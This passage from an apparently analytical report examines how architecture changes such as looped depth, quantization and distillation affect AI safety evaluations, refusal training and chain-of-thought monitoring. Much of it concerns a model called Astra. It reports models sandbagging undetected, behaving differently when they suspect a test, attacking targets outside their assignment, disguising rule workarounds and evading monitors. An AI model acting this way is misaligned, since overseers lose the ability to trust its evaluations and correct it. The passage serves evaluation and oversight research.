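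The cues that models use to recognise tests may also change. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (Singh and Chaudhary, 2026) reports that smaller models rely mainly on the format of the prompt, while larger ones often reason about the situation. The largest models in the study had no more than about 14 billion parameters, but if the pattern continues, removing multiple-choice formatting and similar clues would help less with each larger model. Combining cleaner prompts with a steering vector worked better than either alone, and changed behaviour on about 71% of 200 prompts that had triggered strong awareness. The evaluation then depends on a steering vector that the developer has to refit for each model.

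Evidence of evaluation awareness in the most capable models comes mostly from what they write. OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks with simulated tools and found signs of evaluation awareness in 9.6% of Astra's runs and 2.8% of Sol's. At one high effort setting, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found such signs in 41.1% of Astra's runs and 27.7% of the older GPT-5.5's. Astra's rate rose to 50.6% at maximum effort. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour in Apollo's short evaluation were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way.

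Astra had 53% fewer serious misbehaviour flags than Sol across all the replayed tasks. OpenAI tried to separate awareness from good behaviour by also counting only the tasks where neither model had voiced suspicion, and on those Astra had about 57% fewer. This suggests that voiced awareness does not explain the improvement, but the comparison can't rule out awareness that the models did not write down.

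Training can change a model's awareness of being evaluated even if its architecture stays the same. During Astra's training, OpenAI saw the model reason slightly more often about grading, rewards or monitoring, though this varied between datasets. Checking only the first and last checkpoints would miss when the change happened, and the model's text may also reveal less of this reasoning as training continues.

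Awareness of being tested can make a model look worse as well as better. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) placed Astra in simulated cybersecurity challenges, where it sometimes attacked targets outside its assignment. Its reasoning often considered that the environment might be fake. If it attacked only because it had correctly recognised the simulation, the result is weaker evidence of what it would do on a real network. But AISI notes that in earlier incidents, models from other companies wrongly described real systems as simulated before acting out of bounds.

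The wording of the task also affected the results. Astra showed the behaviour in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't specify whether internet access was allowed, and in 2 of 500 when they more clearly forbade it. A developer who clarifies the instructions between two versions could easily mistake the resulting drop for an effect of better training.

### Low scores that depend on a monitor

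A model cannot solve a hard problem by pretending to be capable, so success without cheating is good evidence of ability. Failure is weaker evidence, because the model may lack the ability or may be sandbagging. OpenAI's system card explains that these are difficult to tell apart from the model's actions alone, and that the chain of thought can help because it may reveal the model's intention.

Many evaluations therefore rely on both a test that produces a low score and a monitor that provides some evidence that the score is genuine. If a developer moves to latent reasoning, the test still runs as before, but the monitor has no text to search for signs of deliberate failure. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that in adversarial tests Astra could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected. A developer that finds the same in its own model should stop treating low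 scores as proof that the model is safe.

When a model misbehaves in a realistic behaviour evaluation, the developer has something to investigate, but good behaviour is weaker evidence if no one can check whether the model suspected a test. METR was somewhat reassured because Sol's cheating was fairly overt and OpenAI had caught and reported it. METR adds that it might worry more about a future model with far fewer visible faults, because that model could have learned to evade detection.

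Evaluators also need access to a model's chain of thought. Apollo had no access to Sol's, so it compared Astra with GPT-5.5 and could not measure how awareness had changed since Sol, Astra's immediate predecessor.

Developers can also check a low score by fine-tuning the model on examples of the task to see whether the ability appears, or by testing their methods on password-locked models. These checks don't need readable reasoning, but developers have to validate them on the new design too.

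### An order for retesting

Evaluators already do less evaluation when a new model closely resembles an old one. In its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR described the model as a low-risk improvement with "no risk-critical changes to affordances, architectures or training incentives". A developer that has changed a model's recurrence or reasoning format can't use that argument to justify less evaluation.

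There is no established rule for when such a developer may stop testing. The order below follows from the failures above and starts with the checks that need the fewest resources.

1. **Fix the deployed settings.** Write down the harness, the context management, the tools, the highest reasoning effort, the number of attempts and, for a looped model, the maximum loops, the exit rule and the cache settings. If the software doesn't enforce these limits, stop here and add them, because later results would not apply to the product.
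2. **Run a small set of tasks in both harnesses.** Use the old and new models in the old harness and in the one the product will use. If the two harnesses agree for both models, keep the old one. If they don't, use the old harness only for comparisons with earlier results and the product's harness to decide whether the model crosses a threshold.
3. **Score the same runs in several ways.** Count cheating as failure, as success and not at all, and count refusals as wrong and as right. If every version falls on the same side of the threshold, the scoring needs no more work. If they disagree, repair the tasks and run them again, or assume that the model has crossed the threshold.
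4. **Test at the highest allowed computation.** Include long prompts with worked examples. Do not stop early because the score has levelled off. If the model reaches a danger threshold without cheating at any setting, stop and treat it as having the capability.
5. **Check whether a low score is believable.** Retest the chain-of-thought monitor on transcripts of known sandbagging from the new model. If it passes and finds nothing, and fine-tuning doesn't raise the score much, accept the result for the tested settings. If the monitor fails, rely on fine-tuning and other checks that work on the new model. If none does, record the capability as unknown.
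6. **Repeat the behaviour evaluations last.** Keep the wording fixed, and compare runs in which the model voices suspicion with runs in which it doesn't. If the model behaves differently in the two groups, or voices suspicion in a large share of runs, replace the scenarios with more realistic ones before drawing any conclusion from good behaviour.

The process can end at the fourth step if the developer finds a dangerous capability, but a claim that the model lacks one must also pass the fifth step. The developer should also repeat the relevant steps when it changes a setting after release. For example, it should repeat the fourth and fifth steps if it raises the maximum number of loops, even though the weights are the same.

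## Retesting refusal training and other trained safeguards

Unlike evaluations, refusal training and unlearning (training a model to lose particular knowledge) change the model's weights, so any later change to the weights can weaken these safeguards. A developer who retests refusals has to measure both how often the model helps with requests it should refuse and how often it refuses harmless ones, because a design change can reduce one error and increase the other.

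### Where refusals sit in a model

Two papers suggested that refusals depend on very little of a model. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda et al., 2024) found that standard safety training acts mainly on the first few tokens of a reply. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso et al., 2024) found one direction in the residual stream that was both necessary and sufficient for refusal in the chat models tested. Adding it to the activations made the models refuse harmless instructions.

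Later work suggests that the first finding depends partly on the training recipe. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared standard direct preference optimization with a staged version on three models, measuring how strongly each suppressed the tokens of 200 unsafe replies. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, average suppression was 3.3 with the standard version and 9.0 with the staged one. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that models keep an internal signal of harmfulness deep into a reply. The signal is clearest at the tokens that mark the start of the assistant's turn, so a safeguard that reads it there depends on the chat format.

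The single-direction account of refusal is also a simplification. *Minionese* (2026) describes two revisions to it from 2025. Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can each produce refusals, and Zhao and colleagues found that models represent harmfulness separately from refusal, so a model can represent a request as harmful and still comply. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal and found a different direction for each, with some features common to all and others specific to one kind. This suggests that a design change could weaken one kind of refusal without affecting the others.

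Researchers have also looked for the parts of the network that produce refusals. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) places them in the feed-forward blocks and the middle of the network. *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that a model's refusal signal grew from the middle layers onwards, but that no small set of components was essential. In a heavily pruned model, the rate of genuine refusals was 32.5% after removing the 30 components that had seemed most important and 32.6% after removing random components. Checking that a successor model has the same "refusal components" therefore doesn't replace testing whether it refuses.

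### Inherited and retrained safeguards

A successor model inherits a safeguard if the developer starts from the old weights, for example by fine-tuning, pruning or quantizing the model. A developer who trains new weights and repeats the old refusal training is retraining the safeguard. Similarly, a developer can reuse a fitted probe or fit a new one with the same method.

To test an inherited safeguard, the developer can run the same prompts through the old and new models and count how many produce different behaviour. For a retrained safeguard, the old error rates are only a rough guide, because the same training may work differently on the new design. The developer has to validate it as if it were new, including on kinds of request that were not in the refusal training.

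Fine-tuning can damage an inherited safeguard even when the data is harmless, as Qi and colleagues reported in 2023. Their 2024 paper suggests this may happen because refusals depend mainly on the first few tokens of a reply, which training on thousands of conversations that all begin helpfully could shift. The paper therefore proposes a fine-tuning method that limits how much those tokens can change. Developers who let customers fine-tune a model should retest refusals on the customers' versions too.

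Distillation is closer to retraining, because a student built on another base model learns to refuse only from its teacher's text. If that text contains few refusals, the student may rarely refuse. A probe for harmful requests can't show whether the student learned to refuse them. Tsatsos's probes still ranked prompts well after distillation, but this shows only that the students represented harmfulness, which Zhao and colleagues found to be separate from refusing.

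### A regression test on a quantized model

Chat models on phones and laptops are usually 4-bit copies of the model the developer evaluated. Each weight in a 4-bit copy takes one of 16 values within its group. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) compared Llama-3.2-3B with a 4-bit copy on harmful jailbreak prompts (requests worded to get past refusals) and on two sets of harmless prompts.

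| Measurement | Prompts | Original | 4-bit copy | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complied with harmful jailbreak prompts | 400 | 45.0% | 34.8% | −10.3 |
| Refused plain harmless requests | 250 | 17.2% | 16.8% | −0.4 |
| Refused harmless requests worded like jailbreaks | 210 | 9.5% | 15.2% | +5.7 |

The quantized copy also refused more harmless requests that were worded like jailbreaks, so it had not become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. A developer who saw only the first row would miss this and conclude that quantization had made the model safer. Combining the two harmless sets would partly hide the problem, since needless refusals rise only from 13.7% to 16.1% overall. The increase in the third row is less certain than the drop in the first, because Kaya had not planned that comparison in advance and did not correct it for multiple tests.

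The test also needs to measure how much answers change by chance. Between the original and the 4-bit copy, the verdict changed on 67 of the 400 jailbreak prompts. Only the original complied on 54 of these, and only the copy complied on the other 13. Random changes would split about evenly, and the probability of a split this uneven is less than one in a million. As a control, Kaya ran an 8-bit copy, whose compliance rate fell by 1.3 points, well within the margin of error.

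Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, show that individual verdicts can change when the same prompts are run in a different order. They gave an 8-bit copy of SmolLM2-1.7B 520 harmful prompts in two orders, eight at a time, and 35 verdicts differed, 15 in one direction and 20 in the other. The overall effect of quantization was much more stable, with refusals rising by 9.2 points in one order and 10.0 in the other.

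The tool that counts refusals can also show a change in safety that didn't happen. Abbas and colleagues compared human labels with the results of a common method, which searches each reply for phrases such as "I can't". The search found only a third of the refusals in a sample that deliberately included known problem cases. It missed some because one family of models used a curly apostrophe that it didn't recognise, and others because the refusal began too late in the reply. If quantization changes how a model phrases its refusals, such a tool will show a change in safety even if the model refuses just as often.

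Even a corrected version exaggerated the effect. Across eight models with fewer than 2 billion parameters, it recorded a 4.7-point drop in refusals at 4 bits. After calibration against human labels, the drop was 3.6 points, and harmful compliance rose by 2.6 points. The calibration assumes that the tools' errors are the same at both precisions, and the human sample was too small to test that assumption properly.

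A developer who finds a change should confirm it on new prompts. Kaya first tested the models on 200 prompts, then repeated the test on the 400 in the table. Llama's drop persisted, but an apparent rise of similar size in Qwen3-4B shrank to 3.8 points and was no longer statistically significant.

### Different copies of the same model

A result for one 4-bit copy is weak evidence about another. Kaya made further versions of Llama-3.2-3B with random errors of the same size as the real rounding errors. Compliance rose in some versions and fell in others, but the average change was close to zero, so the drop came from the specific pattern of rounding. A 4-bit copy in another common format, Q4_K_M, showed no significant change in compliance.

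Ordinary quality checks can miss changes in refusal behavior. When Kaya applied only half of the rounding error, the model predicted text almost as well as before but complied 5.8 points less often. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, found much larger changes in the dangerous direction. In nine of the 51 combinations of model and precision studied, text quality improved or stayed within two points of the original, while refusals of harmful requests fell by at least ten points. In the worst case, the refusal rate of a 4-bit copy of Llama-3.2-1B fell by 68 points while its main quality score rose by 8.

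Seven of these nine were among the 11 copies made with AWQ or GPTQ, two popular methods that use sample text to choose the rounding. One was an AWQ copy of Llama-3.2-3B whose refusal rate fell by 23 points. Kaya's AWQ copy of the same model showed no clear change. The studies used different prompts and made their copies separately, either of which could explain the different results. Kadadekar used language models as judges and tested no model above about 7 billion parameters, but the results are enough to show that a quality score can't replace a refusal test.

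Checking the refusal direction doesn't detect lost refusals either. Chhabra and Khalili (2025), cited by Kaya, found in *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* that the direction hardly moved under 8-bit and AWQ quantization, with a cosine similarity above 0.99. Kadadekar found cosine similarities above 0.97 in every copy measured, including those that had lost most of their refusals.

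Changes in the opening phrases of refusals were a better warning sign. A score based on these changes flagged 22 of 45 quantized copies for further testing, including all ten with the most worrying results. Kadadekar tuned the score on those same copies, so another developer would have to recalibrate it.

### Averages that hide losses

A model's refusal rate can stay the same even when its decision to refuse changes on many prompts. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) tests the effect of lowering the precision of the keys and values that a model stores for earlier tokens, without changing its weights. The table shows the results on 320 harmful prompts as counts, calculated from the published percentages.

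| Model and precision | Refused before | Refused after | Refusals lost | Refusals gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, 3-bit | 209 | 245 | 25 | 61 |
| Mistral-7B, 4-bit | 114 | 107 | 23 | 16 |
| Mixtral-8x7B, 4-bit | 120 | 123 | 19 | 22 |
| Mixtral-8x7B, 3-bit | 120 | 115 | 40 | 35 |

Llama refused 36 more prompts overall but complied with 25 that it had previously refused. At 3 bits, Mixtral refused only five fewer prompts overall, although it complied with a third of those it had originally refused. Abbas and colleagues' reordering test shows that some of these changes are due to chance. The developer should therefore read the prompts that the model stopped refusing to see whether they share a subject.

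Suppose a refusal test has ten categories of 50 prompts each, and the old model refuses 45 in every category. The new model refuses only 25 of the weapons prompts, but it refuses 20 more prompts than the old model across the other nine categories. Both models refuse 450 of the 500 prompts, or 90%, but the refusal rate for weapons prompts has fallen from 90% to 50%. A developer who limits how far refusals may fall in each category will catch this. With many categories, one may cross the limit by chance, which is another reason to repeat the test on new prompts.

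Averaging over models causes the same problem. In Abbas and colleagues' study, the average rate of needless refusals across all eight models rose only from 18.6% to 19.1% at 4 bits, even though the rate rose by 22.4 points in Qwen2.5-0.5B and fell by 15.2 points in Qwen2.5-1.5B.

### Unlearning that rounding undoes

Quantization can also bring back knowledge that unlearning had removed. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested models trained to forget news articles or the Harry Potter books. With unlearning methods designed to also preserve the models' other abilities, the models kept an average of 21% of the unwanted knowledge at full precision, but 83% after 4-bit quantization. The 8-bit versions behaved much like the full-precision models.

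Zhang and colleagues explain this by the size of the rounding steps. A simple quantizer with N bits replaces each weight w with the nearest multiple of a step Δ:

Q(w) = Δ · round(w/Δ), where Δ = max|w| / 2^(N−1)

The largest weight in a block sets the step size used to round the weights in that block. If the largest weight is 0.8, the step is 0.1 at 4 bits and 0.00625 at 8 bits. If unlearning moves a weight from 0.23 to 0.21, both values round to 0.2 at 4 bits, so the change disappears. At 8 bits they round to about 0.231 and 0.213, so most of the change remains.

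A small weight change survives rounding to 4 bits only if it crosses a rounding boundary. When the step is 0.1, a shift of 0.02 does so about one time in five. Unlearning methods keep their changes small to protect the model's other abilities, so rounding removes most of them. The same argument applies to any safeguard added with light fine-tuning, though developers have to measure how much of the suppressed behaviour returns.

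Newer methods prepare the model for quantization. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) simulates rounding on the most sensitive weights during unlearning. With one standard method, the score for knowledge of the unwanted news articles rose from 28.9 to 50.1 after 4-bit quantization. When simulated rounding was added to that method, the 4-bit model scored 28.3. However, the addition also lowered the 4-bit model's score for knowledge it was supposed to keep, from 47.7 to 32.8.

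*Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) uses a different method, whose score on the news articles rose from 19.4 to 28.8 at 4 bits but stayed below the 35.4 of a 4-bit model never trained on them. *KUDA* (2026) reports no consistent recovery of hazardous knowledge at either 8 or 4 bits. Unlearning can therefore survive quantization, but these results come from the methods' own developers and cover only the kinds of quantization they tested.

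### Broken output that looks safe

A damaged model may stop giving harmful answers because it can no longer give coherent ones. The vision-language study found this with pruning, which sets some of a model's weights to zero to save memory or computation. Pruning half of the weights reduced harmful compliance mainly by making the model produce far more incoherent text. By contrast, a 4-bit copy refused 33.9% of harmful requests and gave incoherent output for only 1.9%. A refusal test after pruning should therefore count incoherent replies separately from refusals.

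Unlearning has the same problem. One method in Zhang and colleagues' tests scored a perfect zero on unwanted knowledge at every precision, but also scored zero on the knowledge it was meant to keep. Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, warn that scores based on matching text can fall after quantization simply because the model writes worse.

Their alternative copies the unlearned model's activations into the original model and measures how much of the knowledge the original can still retrieve. On a small Llama model, this score had an AUC of 0.971 for separating models trained on the unwanted data from models that weren't, compared with 0.722 for a common text-matching score. Like a fitted probe, this method may not run if a design change alters the model's width.

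### Experts, diffusion and added reasoning

In a mixture-of-experts model, refusal training may work best on a small share of the experts. *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) ranks experts by how much their activation differs in safety-relevant cases and trains only the highest-ranked ones. In OLMoE and a Qwen model, training about 10% to 15% of the experts in each layer gave the best balance. Training fewer left the model less safe, while training more reduced its general ability and increased needless refusals. A developer who uses this method on a new design has to work out again which experts to train and how many.

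Refusals in mixture-of-experts models are not always more fragile than those in dense models. With stored keys and values reduced to 4 bits, Mixtral lost 16% of its refusals and the dense Mistral-7B lost 20%. At 3 bits, Mixtral lost 33% and Mistral-7B lost 25%. Neither result tests converting a dense model into a mixture of experts. A developer who does this should treat the refusals as inherited from the dense model and compare the two models prompt by prompt, right after the conversion and again after any further training.

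Text diffusion models can fix a later token before an earlier one, so the first tokens they generate may not be the ones at the start of the reply. In *Beyond Token Positions*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) traced how two diffusion models, LLaDA and Dream, responded to harmful prompts. Refusal signals appeared mainly at the start of the reply and in the early rounds of revision, and the tokens fixed early strongly influenced whether the model refused.

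A developer could therefore weaken refusals without changing the weights, just by changing the rule for when the model fixes a token. Such a rule can also strengthen refusals. Wang, Shi and colleagues used one that fixes persistent signs of refusal early, which reduced successful attacks and largely preserved the models' usefulness. *A2D* (2025) instead adapts the safety training to models that generate text in any order. With either method, the developer has to repeat the refusal test whenever the decoding settings change.

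A reasoning stage puts a long text between the request and the answer. If the old refusal training acted mainly on the first tokens of the answer, it may have little effect on how the reasoning begins, and the reasoning may lead the model towards complying. The developer should score the reasoning and the answer separately, since a model could refuse in its answer after writing the harmful details in its reasoning. The developer should also rerun the harmless prompts, because longer reasoning gives the model more chances to conclude wrongly that it should refuse. The model may also recognise a standard set of refusal prompts as a test, so some prompts should resemble real users' requests.

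## Telling the effect of scale from the effect of architecture

Developers rarely change only one thing between models. A successor usually has more parameters, newer training data and more reinforcement learning, and it may also have a different architecture. If a safety tool works less well on the successor, the developer has to find out which change is responsible. If the new architecture is the cause, going back to the old one should fix the problem. If the cause is the model's greater capability, going back to the old architecture won't help much, and the tool will probably do even worse on the next model.

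### Interpretability on large models

Researchers developed circuit analysis on small models, and for some time nobody knew whether it would work on large ones. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz et al., 2023) tested this on Chinchilla, a DeepMind transformer with 70 billion parameters, by studying how it picks the letter of the right answer to a multiple-choice question. Standard techniques such as activation patching still found the attention heads and feed-forward blocks that produced the letter. Explaining what the heads computed was harder. Some seemed to represent an answer's position in the list, but this explained only part of their behaviour when the researchers replaced the usual labels with random ones.

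Researchers applied sparse autoencoders to commercial models a year later. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) trained one with 34 million features on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and found features related to deception and dangerous content. The set of features was incomplete. The model could list every London borough, but the paper found features for only about 60% of them. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour et al., 2024) trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4. When the autoencoder's approximations replaced its real activations, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the compute.

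Circuit tracing has also moved to larger models. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues used transcoders to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku reached its answers. When they asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, they saw the model arrive at "Texas" internally before it answered "Austin". They estimated that the method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

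The methods run on large models and explain part of what they find, but none of these studies measures how much of the unexplained part is due to scale. The missing boroughs, for example, might only mean that 34 million features are too few. To measure the effect of scale, researchers would have to apply one method, with the same effort, to a small and a large model of the same design on a task both can do.

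### How much a model can do without writing

The Dallas question takes two steps of reasoning, and neither appears in the text. Anyone using a chain-of-thought monitor needs to know how much longer such unwritten reasoning can get. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by Ward, Gould, Woodruff and colleagues at Redwood Research and elsewhere, measures this. They tested 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), on 43 benchmarks covering maths, coding, knowledge, tool use and safety-related questions. Prompts and restrictions on the output format stopped the models from writing reasoning before their answers.

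Each question also needed a difficulty, expressed as the time a person would take with a calculator, pen and paper. Ward and colleagues had human data for some benchmarks, ran small trials for others, and used estimates from Claude Opus 4.7 for the rest. They then fitted a logistic curve for each model, which one can write as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(b · log₂(t/h)))

Here t is the time a human takes to do a task, b is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the no-CoT time horizon. When t equals h, the logarithm is zero and the model succeeds half the time.

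A model can sometimes solve tasks longer than its horizon. If h is three minutes and b is 1, the model still solves 27% of six-minute tasks and 12% of twelve-minute tasks without writing anything. An attacker who can try many times would sometimes succeed at these longer tasks, as would a model that runs millions of times a day.

GPT-5.5 had a horizon of about three minutes, and the horizon has doubled every 373 days since 2019, though the 95% interval is wide, from 167 to 691 days. As a check, Ward and colleagues also measured difficulty by the fewest tokens that o3-mini, an older reasoning model, needed to solve each question. On that scale GPT-5.5 reached about 1,500 tokens, and the doubling time was 437 days. The horizon still doubled roughly every year when they used only questions with measured human times or left out any single model.

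If the trend continues, the horizon will be about 7 minutes by 2028 and 25 minutes by 2030. Ward and colleagues think three minutes may be enough for a model to decide whether to follow an instruction or judge whether a scenario looks like a test, but probably not to plan long-term deception. They regard their figures as a lower bound, because reasoning models may do badly simply from lack of practice at answering at once. But some questions test recall more than reasoning. The figures also measure what models can do silently rather than what they usually do.

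The 14 models differ in data and training as well as scale, so the trend does not isolate the effect of scale. It is used here as a baseline for roughly how fast unwritten reasoning has been growing, and a model far above it needs a further explanation.

### Whether capability itself makes models harder to monitor

A more capable model needs its chain of thought for fewer tasks, so we would expect a monitor to learn less from reading it. Guan, Wang and colleagues found some support for this in *Monitoring Monitorability*, the paper behind OpenAI's evaluation suite. A smaller model that reasoned for longer could match the performance of a larger model that reasoned briefly, and it was easier to monitor, though it used more compute in total. This comparison is matched on performance, but model size and reasoning length change together.

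Shorter reasoning isn't necessarily less informative. Raschka, who writes about language model architectures, compares GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller model in the same family. Luna uses about 80% more tokens at similar performance, but few people would call Sol that much less interpretable. Raschka suggests that better models make fewer mistakes and backtrack less, which is plausible for many tasks. But a token count doesn't show whether a shorter chain of thought leaves out failed attempts at a sum, which a monitor doesn't need, or the point where the model decided to trust a hint, which is what the monitor is meant to catch.

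### What changed in GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra is the most important real case, because its monitorability fell while several things changed at once. OpenAI compared it with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, using monitors that saw different parts of each run. Monitors that read only the chain of thought did worse on Astra at most lengths of reasoning, as did monitors that read everything. Monitors that saw only actions and answers did better, partly because Astra more often mentioned in its final answers what had influenced them.

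Most of the drop comes from short chains of thought. Astra wrote less than GPT-5.6 Sol at the same effort setting, and more often wrote nothing or almost nothing. When OpenAI compared longer chains of equal length, the gap largely closed on three sets of tasks. It remained on two others, one about destructive actions and one about a patient's opinion in health questions. In those cases, the planted cue shifted Astra's answers, but its chain of thought gave what looked like an independent reason for them. On impossible coding tasks with short chains, Astra also tended to describe a workaround as ordinary code organisation, while GPT-5.6 Sol more openly called it a way around the rule.

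OpenAI also measured controllability, which is how well a model can follow instructions about its own chain of thought. For example, a prompt may tell the model to alternate upper and lower case or to avoid certain words while it reasons. High controllability is a bad sign for a monitor, since a model that can shape its reasoning on request might also be able to leave things out. Long chains are harder to control, so OpenAI compared chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens:

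| Model | Chains that followed the instruction |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 23.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests, which OpenAI's system card summarises. Astra followed the instructions in 93% of AISI's samples, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Its reasoning was more compressed and contained more phrases with unclear meaning, though AISI could generally understand it. When the models answered maths competition problems without writing any reasoning, AISI estimated Astra's time horizon at 30.9 minutes and GPT-5.6 Sol's at 3.6 minutes. AISI warns that Astra's figure may be inflated because the model may have seen some of the problems in training.

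The jump is far above the trend that Ward and colleagues measured. It is a factor of 8.6, or about 3.1 doublings, which would take more than three years at their central estimate of one doubling every 373 days, and about 17 months at the fastest rate in their interval. The two models are less than a year apart, and a full year on the central trend would have raised GPT-5.6 Sol's 3.6 minutes only to about 7. The comparison is rough, because AISI used only maths competition problems and Ward and colleagues used many kinds of task. But contamination is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because OpenAI separately reports that Astra can do a greatly expanded set of tasks without reasoning.

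Astra evaded monitors more often than its predecessor when OpenAI instructed it to. However, OpenAI found no evidence that Astra could hide long reasoning inside unrelated text.

### What is known about Astra's depth

Shortly before the release, The Information reported that Astra is a looped transformer, a design also known as recurrent depth. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future*, adds that OpenAI researchers said they had limited the technique so that the model's reasoning would stay legible. Raschka notes that the looped design has not been officially confirmed but considers it highly likely. Several experts Kahn quotes were less worried about Astra than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further.

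OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, responded on X that the depth of the company's current frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. This rules out a model that reasons through a hundred hidden passes per token, but not a smaller change that could still matter. GPT-4's depth is not public, and the relevant comparison for the drop in monitorability is with GPT-5.6 Sol. If Pachocki's statement also covers that model, both models have between half and twice GPT-4's depth, so Astra could be up to four times as deep as GPT-5.6 Sol, or shallower. Under ordinary scaling, even doubling the depth would take years.

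*Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* points out that Astra's depth over a whole run could still be large if its loops shared cache slots. Nothing public shows that Astra works this way. Pachocki's figure would account for this sharing if OpenAI calculated depth over the whole run, but the statement doesn't explain how OpenAI calculated it.

### The competing explanations

OpenAI staff attribute the drop to greater capability, not to the architecture or to direct pressure on the reasoning. According to the system card, OpenAI is fairly confident that no significant direct grading of the chain of thought took place, and more confident that architecture does not explain the change in controllability. The card also reports that controllability is correlated with what models can do without reasoning. OpenAI's view deserves weight because it can run experiments on Astra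 that nobody else can, but it has not published those experiments and says it is still investigating the causes.

Extra loops could be one reason Astra can do more without writing, so the correlation doesn't settle whether capability or architecture makes it hard to monitor. The two explanations would then be compatible, because the architecture would make the model more capable in a single forward pass, and that capability would make its text less informative. A better question is whether an ordinary transformer with the same overall ability as Astra would be just as hard to monitor, though no such model exists.

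In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) explains more broadly why monitoring is becoming less reliable. Better pretraining makes models smarter without written reasoning, and they are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning. Models also increasingly mix their reasoning with tool use and with messages to people and other AI systems. OpenAI has to supervise many of those messages, which makes it harder to separate the text it trains from the reasoning it tries to leave alone. This last effect comes from training, but it is compatible with OpenAI's statement that there was no significant direct pressure, because a reward on a message could change the reasoning next to it without anyone grading that reasoning.

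Sheffield and colleagues at Redwood Research consider the cause unclear, but think the public evidence is consistent with added depth being a significant contributor. This claim is modest and hard for outsiders to dispute. The main evidence that depth contributed is the size and timing of the jump in unwritten reasoning, which more depth should improve. The evidence against it is OpenAI's own judgement and Pachocki's limit on the total depth.

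Other commentators suspect the training data, which now contains many discussions of how AI companies monitor chains of thought. A model could learn from them what monitors look for. Some also argue that the drop is too large for ordinary progress to explain, and that OpenAI may have put pressure on the reasoning without noticing. These suspicions have some support, because controllability rose during Astra's reinforcement learning, which OpenAI had not seen in earlier models. Guan and colleagues had also found that reinforcement learning did not materially reduce monitorability in the models they studied. Something about Astra or its training seems to have changed the effect of this stage.

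GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model that OpenAI released after Astra, offers a partial test. OpenAI used the same types of data and training for both models, yet GPT-6 Sol's controllability is only 23.2%, much closer to GPT-5.6 Sol's 16.1% than to Astra's 60.9%. That training recipe alone probably isn't enough to produce Astra's result. It could still matter in combination with a larger model or a longer training run, since "the same types" need not mean the same amounts. OpenAI has not disclosed whether GPT-6 Sol uses loops. If it does, with the same depth as Astra, the comparison would be evidence against depth as the main cause. If it doesn't, its low controllability would be what Redwood's explanation predicts.

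### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | Prediction | Comparison that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Greater overall capability | An ordinary model of equal ability is just as hard to monitor | Ordinary and looped models matched on ability |
| More depth | Unwritten reasoning improves most on multi-step problems, and falls with fewer loops | The same weights at different loop counts |
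| Reasoning mixed with supervised messages | The damage grows during reinforcement learning, most where the two are mixed | Two training runs from one base model, with and without the mixing |
| Training data about monitoring | A model that never saw the documents reveals more | Two models trained with and without them |
| Contaminated maths problems | The 30.9-minute estimate falls on new problems, but the other changes remain | Unpublished problems of the same difficulty |

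The prediction about multi-step problems comes from experiments that Raschka describes in *Beyond Parameters*, a 2025 study of models that reuse their layers. With the number of parameters fixed, reusing layers barely changed how much knowledge the models stored but improved their performance on multi-step maths. Adding parameters increases both. If Astra without written reasoning improved much more on multi-step problems than on recall, that would suggest depth was the cause, though training on more maths could produce the same pattern.

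Several explanations may be partly right, so a comparison should estimate how much each contributes. Suppose researchers train four models, small and large, with and without loops, and a monitor gets these invented scores:

| | Ordinary | Looped |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Large | 0.70 | 0.50 |

Going from small to large lowers the score by 0.10 in the ordinary design, and adding loops lowers it by 0.04 in the small model. If the effects simply added up, the large looped model would score 0.66. It scores 0.50, so the combination accounts for a further 0.16. A developer who tested loops only on the small model would have concluded that they were nearly harmless. Testing scale only on ordinary models would also have missed most of the loss. With scores for only the small ordinary model and the large looped one, nobody could tell how much of the 0.30 drop came from scale, from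 loops or from their combination. Outsiders are in roughly this position with GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra.

### Changing the number of loops

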